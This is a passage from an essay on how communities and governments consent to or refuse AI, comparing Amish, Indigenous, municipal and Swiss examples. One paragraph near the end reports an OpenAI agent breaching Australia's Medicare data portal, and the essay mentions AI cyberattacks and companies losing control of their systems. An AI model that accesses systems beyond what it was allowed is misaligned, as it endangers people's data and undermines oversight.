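President Trump tried another approach in an executive order in December 2025. He told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still has to win in court or persuade Congress. Trump also called for legislation to override state AI laws, but said the proposal should exempt the states' own purchase and use of AI. The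 order is therefore unlikely to affect a city's vote on police cameras. A city's attempt to regulate a private AI service is more at risk, because the state law it relies on could become a target.

Some members of Congress kept trying to override state AI laws in 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June draft by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Such proposals would not necessarily have overridden city decisions. DLA Piper's *US Federal* explains that one draft, the Great American AI Act, would not apply to AI after its deployment or to state laws of general applicability. A city could probably still have decided how its police use a finished product, even though its state could not have regulated how the developer built it.

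By December 4, 2026, the proposals had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three major bills on advanced AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Trahan, who co-wrote the June draft, is behind one of them. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. That would give cities some protection from risks they can't keep out themselves.

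None of the three bills is law, and leaving state laws in place does not by itself give cities more power. California could pass stricter rules for AI developers than Congress does and still refuse to let San Diego decide about Waymo. The city council would have to persuade the state legislature to give it that power, which was the aim of its September resolution.

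## What the cases share and where they differ

In a single vote, San Diego's council stopped its police from using license plate cameras, but it could only ask the state for a say over driverless taxis. The table compares the cases on the eight questions posed at the start. Each entry describes how an arrangement usually works.

| Case | Who decides | What it gates | If nobody decides | Who must prove the case | Enforcement | Reversal | Dissenters | If neighbors adopt |
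|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amish district | Baptized members, led by a bishop | Owning, using, place of use | Old bans stand; new devices get an informal trial | Member who wants a change | Church discipline, shunning | Review twice a year | Argue, break the rule quietly or leave | Businesses lose customers |
| Mennonite and Haredi devices | Church leaders or rabbinic committee | Features of a device | Makers can sell first | Varies | The device itself, social pressure | New ruling by leaders | Change church or phone, sometimes at a price | Work pulls members online |
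| Amish legal exemptions | Legislature or court | A legal duty | The duty applies | Usually the claimant; the state under strict scrutiny | Statute or court order | Repeal or new ruling | Leave the church and lose the exemption | Everyone else already complies |
| Te Hiku Media | Broadcaster owned by five tribes | Recordings and speech tools | Companies scrape public audio | Whoever wants access | License, possession of the archive | New terms, but trained models remain | Speakers can withhold recordings | Other models learn Māori anyway |
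| Navajo Nation | Elected council | Genetic research on its land | The ban continues | Researcher | Tribal law | Council vote | Join a study elsewhere | Relatives' DNA reveals shared information |
| UN consent standard | A people's own representatives | Laws and projects that affect them | The state often proceeds | State or developer, in principle | National law, where it exists | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the people's rules | Projects go up next door |
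| Cambridge | City council, advised by residents | Hazardous DNA experiments | Work follows federal guidelines | Researchers | Fines, laboratory closures | Council vote | Campaign or work elsewhere | An escape could cross the border |
| Engineered mice | Island voters, by the researchers' promise | Release of the mice | No release | Researchers | That promise, federal approval | Trapping, perhaps | Vote, but no way to opt out | Mice cross town lines |
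| Data center pauses | Council, sometimes voters | Large buildings | Old zoning applies | Council must justify the pause | Refusal of permits | Expiry or repeal | Vote, lobby or sue | Shared water and power |
| Police cameras | Council or police chief | Purchase and use | Police may buy | Police, where an ordinance requires it | Budget and contract | Review or end of contract | Vote, speak at hearings | Cameras elsewhere record residents |
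| Driverless taxis in California | State agencies | Road use and fares | No service without a permit | Company | State permits | Suspension | Cities can object | One set of rules statewide |

### Five possible common features

Communities differ in whether they make a technology's supporters prove their case before going ahead. Researchers had to do so in Cambridge and still do on Navajo land. But a council that pauses data centers has to justify the pause, and San Francisco's police can use a new tool for a year before they submit a policy for it. An Amish district is strict about changing old rules, but it lets a device without precedent spread until somebody objects.

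The burden seems to fall on the newcomer mainly when the group already has a rule that covers the technology. A moratorium can quickly provide such a rule, as Cambridge's did when it made Harvard wait for the residents' review.

The group that decides is often small, like an Amish district of about 20 households, but San Diego has about 1.4 million people. In a small group, members can see what others do and talk about it without hiring anyone. Larger groups use review boards and annual reports, which cost money but can reveal things that neighbors can't see, such as a camera's sharing settings. Small groups also have less bargaining power than the Haredi rabbis had with Israel's phone companies.

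Many groups watch others adopt a technology first. Amish districts pay attention to neighboring districts, and Minnesota suburbs have copied one another's moratoria. Cambridge and the two islands had much less experience to draw on, because Cambridge's experiments were new and nobody had released mice like those proposed for the islands. Watching works best when harm appears soon, is easy to see, and can still be undone. Mountain View could have watched another city's cameras for years without learning that outside agencies were searching that city's data. Somebody also has to go first, and the Amish can be patient partly because other people try technologies before they do.

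Almost all of these decisions can be reopened, but a refusal is usually easier to reverse than an acceptance. The Navajo Nation Council could lift its ban at any session, but it could not make scientists forget what they had learned from Navajo DNA. Accepting a telephone is easier to undo, because a household that disconnects one is roughly back where it started. The long Amish trial period therefore makes more sense for telephones than for a model trained on a community's recordings.

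Control over something that others need best explains which refusals hold. Researchers need access to Navajo land and patients, developers need building permits, and Flock needs cities to renew their contracts. OpenAI did not need Te Hiku's archive, so Te Hiku could not stop it from training on Māori speech. In a church district, the members themselves need something from the group, because they want to belong. This is why a district can govern its members closely but outsiders hardly at all.

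However, this evidence overrepresents groups with some power, because communities that had nothing to bargain with and never reached a decision leave fewer records.

### What makes a refusal hold

The refusals rely on social sanction, contract, the law of a sovereign nation, or power that a state has delegated to a town. Each binds different people and fails under different pressures.

Social sanctions bind people who want to remain members of a group. They work without a court, and a legislature that overrides city rules can't make a congregation approve of smartphones. But they depend on members noticing what others do, so they fail when a new interface looks like something the group already permits, as when a chatbot answers an ordinary telephone call.

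A contract binds only those who sign it. If a company accepted Te Hiku's license and then moved its servers abroad, it would still have to keep the terms, although suing it might be harder. But the license would not bind a company that scraped the data without agreeing to it. A contract also may not cover functions added after it is signed, such as when a license-plate reader gains the ability to search for people.

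A sovereign nation's law can bind people in its territory who never agreed to it. Buffalo's Fire reports that the Northern Cheyenne ban on server farms and cloud campuses applies to tribal employees and to "any person or entity" that tries to proceed with one. The ban also covers projects promoted "by any similar name or description", which could stop a developer from avoiding it by renaming a project.

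Relocation is harder to prevent. *Saint Regis Mohawk Tribe Opposes Hyperscale Data Center Development Near Akwesasne* (Rickert, 2026) reports that the tribe's council formally opposed hyperscale data centers on and near its territory. The council can refuse a project on its own land, but beyond the border it may only be able to object or sue. For example, News From The States (2026) reports in *Developers eye Native nations, tribal communities for new data center projects* that officials in Page, Arizona, a small city beside the Navajo Nation, approved a land sale agreement that prepares for a future data center.

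The power a state delegates to its towns also fails when a company relocates, and the state can take that power away by preempting local law. It gives towns almost no protection against scraping, because control over land and purchases doesn't extend to what a company copies from residents' websites.

Some groups combine several kinds of enforcement, so someone who gets past one barrier may meet another. The kosher phone began with rabbinic pressure and agreements with phone companies, and a statute now supports it. Some universities help the Navajo review board by asking their researchers for proof of tribal approval.

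### Nations and towns

A town and a tribal nation can issue refusals that look alike. The elected council of either may ban data centers and cite water and electric bills, but the two councils get their authority from different sources.

In *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the merger of Pittsburgh, which had more than 320,000 people, with neighboring Allegheny, which had about 130,000. Pennsylvania let the two cities merge if a majority of their combined voters agreed. Most voters in Allegheny opposed the merger, but Pittsburgh's larger majority outvoted them. The Court reasoned that cities are subdivisions of a state and "at all times wholly under its legislative control". Ballotpedia's *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* explains that the opinion lets states make such decisions with or without the citizens' consent. Many states have since given cities broader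 powers, known as home rule, but the U.S. Constitution still gives a city little protection from its own state.

A tribal nation keeps whatever powers of self-government it has not given up by treaty or lost through federal law, while a town generally has only the powers that state law gives it. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court described tribal nations as "separate sovereigns preexisting the Constitution". Arizona therefore can't preempt the Navajo Nation Council the way California can preempt San Diego's city council. Congress can, because the Court has long held that Congress has "plenary authority" to limit tribal self-government.

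The Navajo moratorium is therefore a government's decision and should not be treated as one more example of local opinion. An agency that lists tribes as "stakeholders" and invites them to a public hearing is treating governments like members of the public. Ironcloud (2026), in *As Data Centers Sidestep Tribal Consultations, Tribal Nations Are Fighting Back*, argues that New York's moratorium only looks like accountability, because it lacks the structural change that would make accountability a requirement.

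The right to decide also doesn't depend on deciding cautiously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010) explains that many defenders of Indigenous sovereignty base it on a history in which states took these peoples' land and denied that they were equal sovereigns. A nation has as much authority to build data centers as to ban them. Turtle Talk's *Data Centers in Indian Country* (2026), a post on an Indigenous law blog, describes some tribes that reject data centers, some that embrace them, and some that have paused to study them. *The Data Center Debate Taking Over Native American Tribes* (Ironcloud, 2026) finds that Native candidates are also divided over AI infrastructure.

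Guaranteeing members' individual rights would not protect this authority. The Canadian philosopher Kymlicka (1998) points out in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* that a state can disempower a national minority without violating any member's civil or political rights. It can encourage outsiders to settle in the minority's homeland, redraw the boundaries of the unit the minority governs, or reduce that unit's powers. The people of Allegheny became full citizens of a larger Pittsburgh, which may be tolerable for a city. If a state absorbed an Indigenous nation in the same way, the nation's members could keep their votes but lose their people's only government.

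### Who may speak for a community

Sovereignty helps to settle which government decides, but that government's leaders may still misrepresent its people. In *Multiculturalism as Fairness*, a critical review of Kymlicka's work, Kukathas (1997) argues that groups are partly political creations, so giving a group rights can tie its members' interests to the views of whoever dominates it. For example, the Aboriginal political elite opposed a group of Ngarrindjeri women in South Australia who disputed politically sensitive claims about their culture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that leaders may exaggerate agreement within a group because appearing united strengthens the group's case.

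A company could misuse this argument by dismissing a refusal as the work of an elite and then accepting the same elite's signature on a contract. People also don't usually call a city council's vote invalid because many residents disagree with it.

It seems reasonable to require stronger authority for decisions that are harder to undo. If Te Hiku refuses a developer, Māori speakers who object can press it to reconsider, but once it hands over the archive, nobody can be sure of getting every copy back. A refusal can also do lasting harm, since a Navajo patient may die before research resumes, but the council can still change its decision for later patients.

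### Protecting a group and restricting its members

Kymlicka divides the rights a group might claim into external protections and internal restrictions. An external protection is a right against outsiders, which makes the group less vulnerable to the larger society's economic and political power. An internal restriction is a right against the group's own members, which the group can use to suppress dissent. Kymlicka thinks liberals should support external protections that make groups more equal and reject restrictions on members' freedom to question authority and custom.

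Te Hiku's control of its archive is mostly an external protection. An Amish telephone rule limits members, but only mildly, because adults promised to follow it and can still argue against it. A ban on chatbots is harder to classify because it may protect a church from a company's influence, but it also removes a private place to ask questions, like the one Malki used while planning to leave her Haredi community.

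The case of Santa Clara Pueblo, in New Mexico, shows how a community's right to decide for itself can protect it from outside control and also exclude people affected by its decisions. From 1939 the pueblo admitted the children of men who married outside the tribe, but not the children of women who did. Julia Martinez's children grew up on the reservation, yet they could not vote in tribal elections and had no right to stay there after their mother died. The U.S. Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear her suit, which left the dispute to the tribe's own institutions. The trial judge had earlier reasoned that the people of Santa Clara should choose because they "must live with the decision every day", but the Martinez children, who could not vote, had to live with it too.

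Kymlicka rejects such restrictions in principle, but he also opposes forcing liberal rules on a national minority except in cases of gross abuse, such as slavery or genocide. Kukathas replies that Kymlicka's principles then make little difference in practice. The legal scholar Janet Halley, writing in Boston Review, thinks the problems with cultural rights go deeper than conflicts over women's rights.

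In a 2001 talk, *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, the political philosopher Okin objects on behalf of a group's least powerful members, arguing that anyone who claims rights for the group should make sure its women are consulted, and "not just" its elders or men. Equal votes may not be enough, because people who can leave a group more easily have more influence within it. Okin takes this idea from the economist Albert Hirschman and applies it to marriages that a husband can end more easily than a wife. In an Amish district, a man with a construction business could take his trade with him if he left, but a woman who has spent twenty years raising children at home may have no income if she leaves. Her objection to a rule may therefore carry less weight than his, even though their votes count the same.

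Okin goes further and suggests that groups seeking official recognition should first make their marriage and divorce laws equal. Bhikhu Parekh, replying in Boston Review, calls it "impractical, dangerous, and counterproductive" to make group rights depend on such reforms. Spinner-Halev (2001), in *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression*, adds that it matters who imposes the reform. A mostly Jewish legislature in Israel is not neutral when it rewrites Muslim family law. Congress would not be neutral either if it told the Navajo Nation to reform its institutions before its research ban could count. Okin's milder demand avoids this problem because a nation can consult its own women without an outside government ordering it to.

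Kukathas relies on exit instead. He recognizes no group rights, only the freedom of individuals to form and leave associations, and wants the state to stay out of a group's affairs. This fits an Amish district fairly well, because members join as adults. But Kukathas accepts that such a state would tolerate communities that leave children illiterate or deny them medical care, and a child can't simply leave. In *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), he also acknowledges that the right of exit depends on the group, the society outside it, and the role and status of the person who wants to leave.

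Zucker (2022) argues in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* that the choice between letting members leave and having the state intervene is a false one, because it ignores how the state contributes to members' vulnerability. The Amish and Haredi cases support this, since the Social Security exemption and Israel's law on kosher phone numbers both make it harder to leave. A government could let former members buy missing pension credits, or let phone customers keep their numbers, without changing a religious rule.

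The option to leave helps dissenters less in an Indigenous nation than in a church. A Navajo citizen can get around the research ban by joining a study elsewhere. But if she objects to how the council uses the land, moving away means giving up her home in the nation's territory, and there is no other Navajo homeland she can move to.

Most residents of a town moved there for a job or a house, or were born there, and none vowed to live by shared values. The council can reasonably decide what the police buy and what developers build, since residents have to settle those questions together. It would have a much weaker case for banning chatbots in people's homes. That would be an internal restriction, and residents have not made the adult promise that supports an Amish rule. Okin's question about who was consulted applies to towns too. A woman hiding from a violent partner has a strong interest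 in who can search police camera records, but she may be afraid to speak at a public hearing.

Moving to another town is legal, and nobody shuns people for doing it, though they may lose a job or an affordable home. Moving helps only if the next town is different. Someone who leaves a strict church because she wants a smartphone can buy one almost anywhere, but someone who leaves a town to get away from AI will probably find it at the next town's hospital and at her next job.

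## Forms of consent and exemption for AI

How much a person can refuse AI depends on how it reaches her. Even if she can't get away from AI by moving, she can keep chatbots out of her home, and her hospital could let her deal with a human instead. The table lists a suggested right for each of the five channels described at the start. Some places already grant parts of these rights, but none seems to grant all five.

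| How AI arrives | Right | Who holds it | When it applies | Duty on developers or agencies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' own use | To set rules for members | A church, school or other group that people can leave | A new kind of use appears | Let groups switch AI features off, and announce new ones | Less convenience and income for members |
| Data | To license or refuse training | Whoever guards the group's archive | Training, or a substantially new use | Ask first and keep a record of sources | Worse tools in that language or field |
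| Services | To use paper and have a person decide | Each resident | On request, without giving a reason | Keep staff who can decide a case themselves | More staff, slower service |
| Data centers | To approve or refuse a site | The government of that land | A proposal above a set size | Publish power, water and noise figures before signing anything | Lost tax revenue |
| Effects on society | To have a say in the common decision | Everyone affected, through representatives | A developer plans a model that could do serious harm elsewhere | Test it, wait for approval, report incidents quickly | Benefits come later, and minorities can lose |

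Of the five forms, only the right to use paper and have a human decide belongs to each resident individually, because one person can use it without taking the AI away from anyone else. The other four need a group decision, since one member can't license a shared archive or turn down a data center for the whole town.

### The Amish as a model for members' use

A church or private school can already make rules for the people who join it, but it often lacks a product that fits those rules. Allen Hoover had to strip down a computer himself for plain communities, and few groups have someone who can do that. Developers could help by letting a group turn off AI features in ordinary software and by announcing any update that adds new ones.

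Several writers think that people outside plain communities could also decide together about AI. In Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024), an internet scholar describes giving a long paper from the scholar's lab to Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions from documents the user supplies. It wrote a good abstract, produced a podcast, and declined to say whether snakes are amphibians because the documents weren't about biology. The scholar had warned students that ChatGPT was unreliable, but this tool seemed good enough to depend on, and the scholar worried that students would never learn to read and synthesize for themselves. The scholar ends by asking whether scholars and writers can have "an Amish-inspired conversation" about what they want from AI.

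It doesn't say who would decide after the conversation ended. A university could decide, because it sets the exams and awards the degrees, and can therefore require students to summarize a paper unaided. Freelance writers have no such body, and one who gives up AI may lose work to another who doesn't.

Ems also recommends deciding collectively about AI, but warns that modern society cannot adopt the Amish model in full. Amish communities have limited medicine and strictly enforced gender roles, and few outsiders would accept those in return for better decisions about phones.

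Another difficulty is that AI products change every few months, whereas Amish districts can watch a device for years before they rule on it. In Front Porch Republic's *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country*, the historian Dixie Dillon Lane argues that nobody can judge each new tool as it appears, so a community should first decide about whole categories. The Amish rejected owning cars as a category, which left them room to decide when they might ride in one. A school could similarly decide whether to allow AI in its classrooms, then make exceptions to whichever rule it chose.

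This seems the most practical of the proposals, because a rule about a category covers products that nobody has invented yet. Its weakness is that AI is also built into products from other categories, such as word processors and search engines, and in Ohio it answered an ordinary telephone. A school would probably do better to define the category by purpose, for example by ruling that no AI may grade essays, whatever program it comes in.

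Harding reports in the Daily Wire that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, predicted on the *Decoder* podcast in October 2026 that "a lot of humanity may choose not to live at the technological frontier". Gates compared these future holdouts to the Amish and thought people might prefer what they get from helping one another. But the Amish are a few hundred thousand people who make much of their living by selling to a far larger and richer society. A large part of humanity could not live that way, because too few customers would be left at the frontier.

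### Licenses for data

To protect a group like Te Hiku Media from a company that never signs its license, a law would have to require developers to get permission before training on the group's archive. The law should probably cover recordings and records that a group has compiled and looks after, but not everything outsiders have written about it. Developers would also have to record what they trained on, because otherwise the group couldn't tell whether they had complied.

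A guardian could reduce the disadvantage to speakers of a small language by licensing some purposes, such as medical translation, and refusing others, such as voice imitation.

A local government usually can't create this right. In the Swiss canton (state) of Zurich, campaigners proposed a right to protection from the use of personal data without consent. A committee report, Kantonsrat Zürich's *Antrag der Kommission für Staat und Gemeinden* (2025), points out that Swiss federal law governs dealings between private parties. The canton could therefore have applied the right to its own offices but not to an AI company.

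### The right to an offline life in Switzerland

On June 18, 2023, voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva added a right to "digital integrity" to its constitution by 100,286 votes to 6,160, or 94 percent. According to *Message concernant la garantie des constitutions révisées* (Conseil fédéral suisse, 2024), the Swiss government's review of the change, the right includes protection against misuse of personal data, security online, the right to be forgotten and the right to an offline life.

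Neuchâtel followed on November 24, 2024. *Rapport d'information du Conseil d'État au Grand Conseil* (Conseil d'État de Neuchâtel, 2024) records 40,817 votes in favor, about 92 percent, and 3,789 against, on a turnout of 32.8 percent. The new article appears in *Décret modifiant la Constitution de la République et Canton de Neuchâtel* (Grand Conseil de Neuchâtel, 2024), whose title also mentions the right to an offline life.

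In Geneva the right seems to work, at least for dealing with the government in person. The cantonal government, the État de Genève, had 191 procedures online in 2025, and in fields such as construction and education more than 95 percent of users chose them. It planned to add about twenty more in 2026, including applications for boat moorings and the first step of a police complaint. It says its physical counters remain open, as the constitution requires. A Geneva resident in the position of the Amish in Mille Lacs County, which had moved its building permits online, could therefore apply in person.

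This option existed before the vote. A Geneva law from 2016 had already made online services optional and free, and its text (État de Genève) states that they do not replace service at the counter or by post. The constitutional right mainly makes the option harder to remove, because legislators would need the voters' approval to repeal it.

The right has two gaps that matter for AI. First, it binds only cantonal and communal authorities and other bodies that carry out public tasks for them, so a bank or an employer can still require people to use an app. Second, it covers how people reach an office but does not explicitly cover what happens to their papers afterwards. The État de Genève describes the online channel as vital to some offices because digitization has automated parts of their work, so a paper form may end up in the same system as all the other forms.

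Researchers at the University of Geneva made 22 recommendations about AI in 2026 at the canton's request. They proposed a register of AI systems that make decisions, a published self-assessment of risks every two years, and appeals that could compensate people harmed by a system. As of late September, the register and the appeals were still only recommendations, according to ICTjournal's *La future stratégie IA de Genève face au défi de la confiance* (2026). A Genevan who files an application on paper therefore has no public list that shows whether software will rank it.

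Campaigners in Zurich tried to close this gap with an initiative for a right not to be judged by a machine and a right to an offline life. *Kantonale Volksabstimmungen vom 30. November 2025* (University of Fribourg, 2025) reports that the cantonal parliament rejected the initiative by 170 to 5 but backed a milder text by 100 to 75. The milder text provided for access to state services without a computer, subject to exceptions in law. Under it, a person, and not an algorithm alone, would normally make any decision that restricts someone's constitutional rights.

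Zurich's government opposed both versions, arguing that keeping several channels open and limiting automation would cost considerably more, though it could not yet say how much. Voters rejected both on November 30, 2025 (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, *Kantonale Volksabstimmung vom 30. November 2025, Feststellung der Rechtskraft der Ergebnisse*, 2025). Members of the parliamentary committee had thought the initiative might well pass, since Geneva's had. The result doesn't show whether voters disliked the cost, the stronger wording or the idea itself, but it does mean that the huge majorities in Geneva and Neuchâtel are a poor guide to what other places will accept.

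The cost objection gets stronger as fewer people use the counter. Suppose an office handles 10,000 applications a year and its counter costs 100,000 francs. The counter costs 10 francs per application if everyone applies in person, but 200 francs if only 5 percent do. Charging those people the full amount would in effect limit the right to residents who can afford it, so all taxpayers would have to share the cost. For an AI system, they would also have to pay for people with the skill and authority to decide a case without the system's answer. These people are expensive, and they may lose the skill if they rarely use it.

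### Approval for data centers

A town or tribal nation deciding whether to accept a data center needs the facts early, so the developer should have to publish the expected power use, water use and noise before officials sign a non-disclosure agreement or a land sale.

Neighboring towns that share the water have a good claim to a hearing and to compensation. Giving each town a veto would go too far, because a dozen towns may draw on one river and a single refusal would bind them all. Indigenous peoples can make a stronger claim when a project affects their lands or water, under the principle of free, prior and informed consent.

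### One vote or ten

How much a local decision can achieve depends on how far an AI system's effects spread. Suppose ten districts have 100 voters each. In six districts, 70 voters want the system and 30 oppose it, and in the other four the numbers are reversed. A single vote across all ten districts would adopt the system by 540 to 460, so 460 people would get something they opposed.

If each district votes separately, six adopt the system and four refuse it. These votes overrule 180 opponents in the six districts and 120 supporters in the four, 300 people in total. Voting separately gives 160 more people the outcome they wanted.

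That advantage depends on refusal protecting the districts that refuse. Suppose the system makes cyberattacks easier, and the attacks reach all ten districts once six have adopted it. Refusal then protects nobody, and 460 people again get what they opposed. The result is arguably worse than under the joint vote, because the 120 supporters in the refusing districts also suffer the attacks without having the system.

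Many real effects would reach only some people. Each of the 280 opponents in the four refusing districts whom the effects reach adds one person to the 300 already dissatisfied. Once the effects reach 160 of them, or 57 percent, separate votes leave as many people dissatisfied as the joint vote does. This figure is only an illustration, since it counts a mild annoyance the same as a serious injury, and missing a benefit the same as suffering a harm. But a government choosing between local and national votes should first try to estimate how far the effects will spread.

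### Effects that no locality can refuse

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government heard about the breach only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

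Australians were in much the same position as voters in the four refusing districts. Those who had never used an OpenAI product had no more protection than those who used one every day, and a town council could not have kept the agent out of a national portal by banning chatbots. The breach also suggests that a modest duty to tell an affected government within days instead of months would help.

People need a say at a higher level to influence whether companies build such systems. A national legislature could require approval before a company trains or releases a model that might do serious harm, but foreigners would still have no vote. If the US Congress had to approve each new model, Australians could influence the decision only through a treaty or their own government's threat to close its market to the company.

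In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and there is "strong public buy-in". This puts the burden of proof on developers, as the Navajo Nation does with geneticists. But the statement doesn't say which public has to agree, or how many people. In the ten districts, the 54 percent of voters who wanted the system were a clear majority, but few people would call that strong buy-in.

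Others have gone to court instead of waiting for a vote. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division on November 12, 2026. They asked a San Francisco court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, citing cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology might one day destroy humanity. Public Citizen, one of the four groups, also stresses bioweapons in its release, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026).

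The groups have gone to court partly because Congress has not given the public a decision to take part in. The suit is not a form of consent, since a judge will decide for hundreds of millions of users if the groups win, and the companies will go on deciding if they lose. It could still matter for consent, because a court order would give legislators time to act before the next models arrive.

### Holdouts and free riders

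Critics of group rights worry that a few people could block what everyone else wants, or demand payment for agreeing to it. If each of the ten districts could veto the system for all of them, the four refusing districts would stop it everywhere and overrule 540 people, more than under any of the other arrangements.

Most of the rights in the table avoid this. A resident who files on paper doesn't stop her neighbor from using a chatbot, and a church's rule binds only its members. A town that refuses a data center controls only its own land, so the developer can look elsewhere. A group with an irreplaceable archive can hold out for a high price, but so can anyone who owns something rare. A local veto would be a serious problem for effects that reach everybody, which is why localities in the table get a say but no veto. This means a minority with good reasons may be outvoted.

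A district that refuses AI could be accused of free riding if it still takes a medicine that scientists discovered with AI. This seems harmless in most cases, because one more patient doesn't take the discovery away from anyone. The complaint is fairer when a group uses a service every day and leaves others to bear the burdens of providing it, as a town does if it relies on chatbots but won't have a data center nearby.

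The Amish exemption from Social Security addresses a similar complaint about free riding by requiring members to give up the benefits along with the tax. That would be hard to copy for AI, since nobody would want to deny a sick child a medicine because scientists used AI to find it. A charge would work better. Heavy AI users, wherever they live, could pay rates that compensate the towns that host data centers. Companies also free ride when they earn money from an AI agent while people abroad bear part of the risk.

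### Members who become poorer

People who refuse AI may lose their livelihoods. *Towards Designing for Resilience* describes a jewelry and clothing designer in Pittsburgh who wrote her first business plan with the AI tool BizChat and won a place in a fashion week program with grant funding. A designer who refused the tool might compete for the same places with a weaker application.

The workshops that introduced BizChat treated refusal as a legitimate outcome. Participants compared the tool's results and discussed when to use it, adapt it or leave it alone. Such discussion helps people refuse with some idea of what they are giving up, but it doesn't replace the grant.

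The loss could become much larger. Gates expects humanoid robots to take over physical work fairly soon, and he worries most about a transition of about twenty years with "winners and losers". An Amish furniture shop can probably keep some customers who want handmade tables, but a whole region of carpenters and builders is less likely to.

A government could reduce this loss by taxing AI companies and paying every resident an equal share, whether or not they use AI. People who refused AI would still be poorer than their neighbors, but they could afford to keep refusing. The argument for letting a group accept that loss is good for adults who chose it but weaker for their children. A community that keeps AI out of its schools should at least make sure a child who leaves at 18 can learn to use it, or the exemption will repeat the problem Justice Douglas saw in *Yoder*.

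### Safety that depends on outsiders

The Amish depend on outsiders for military defense, and many go to ordinary hospitals when they are seriously ill. A community without AI would depend on outsiders in more ways. Its bank would need outsiders, probably using AI, to find flaws in its software before criminals did, and its members would rely on the national government to stop an engineered disease.

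This dependence is real, but most towns also depend on a national army, and few people think they should lose control of their zoning because of it. Dependence is a good reason to make a hospital check its software for security flaws, but a weak reason to put chatbots in a school that doesn't want them.

The more serious problem is that companies may lose control of their own systems. A community that never used AI would then be as exposed as everyone else, and it would have fewer people who understand what is happening. Gates argues that competing companies can't be responsible for preventing this and that governments have to be. People who reject AI therefore have as much reason as anyone to take part in national decisions about it, but many Amish people don't vote in national elections.
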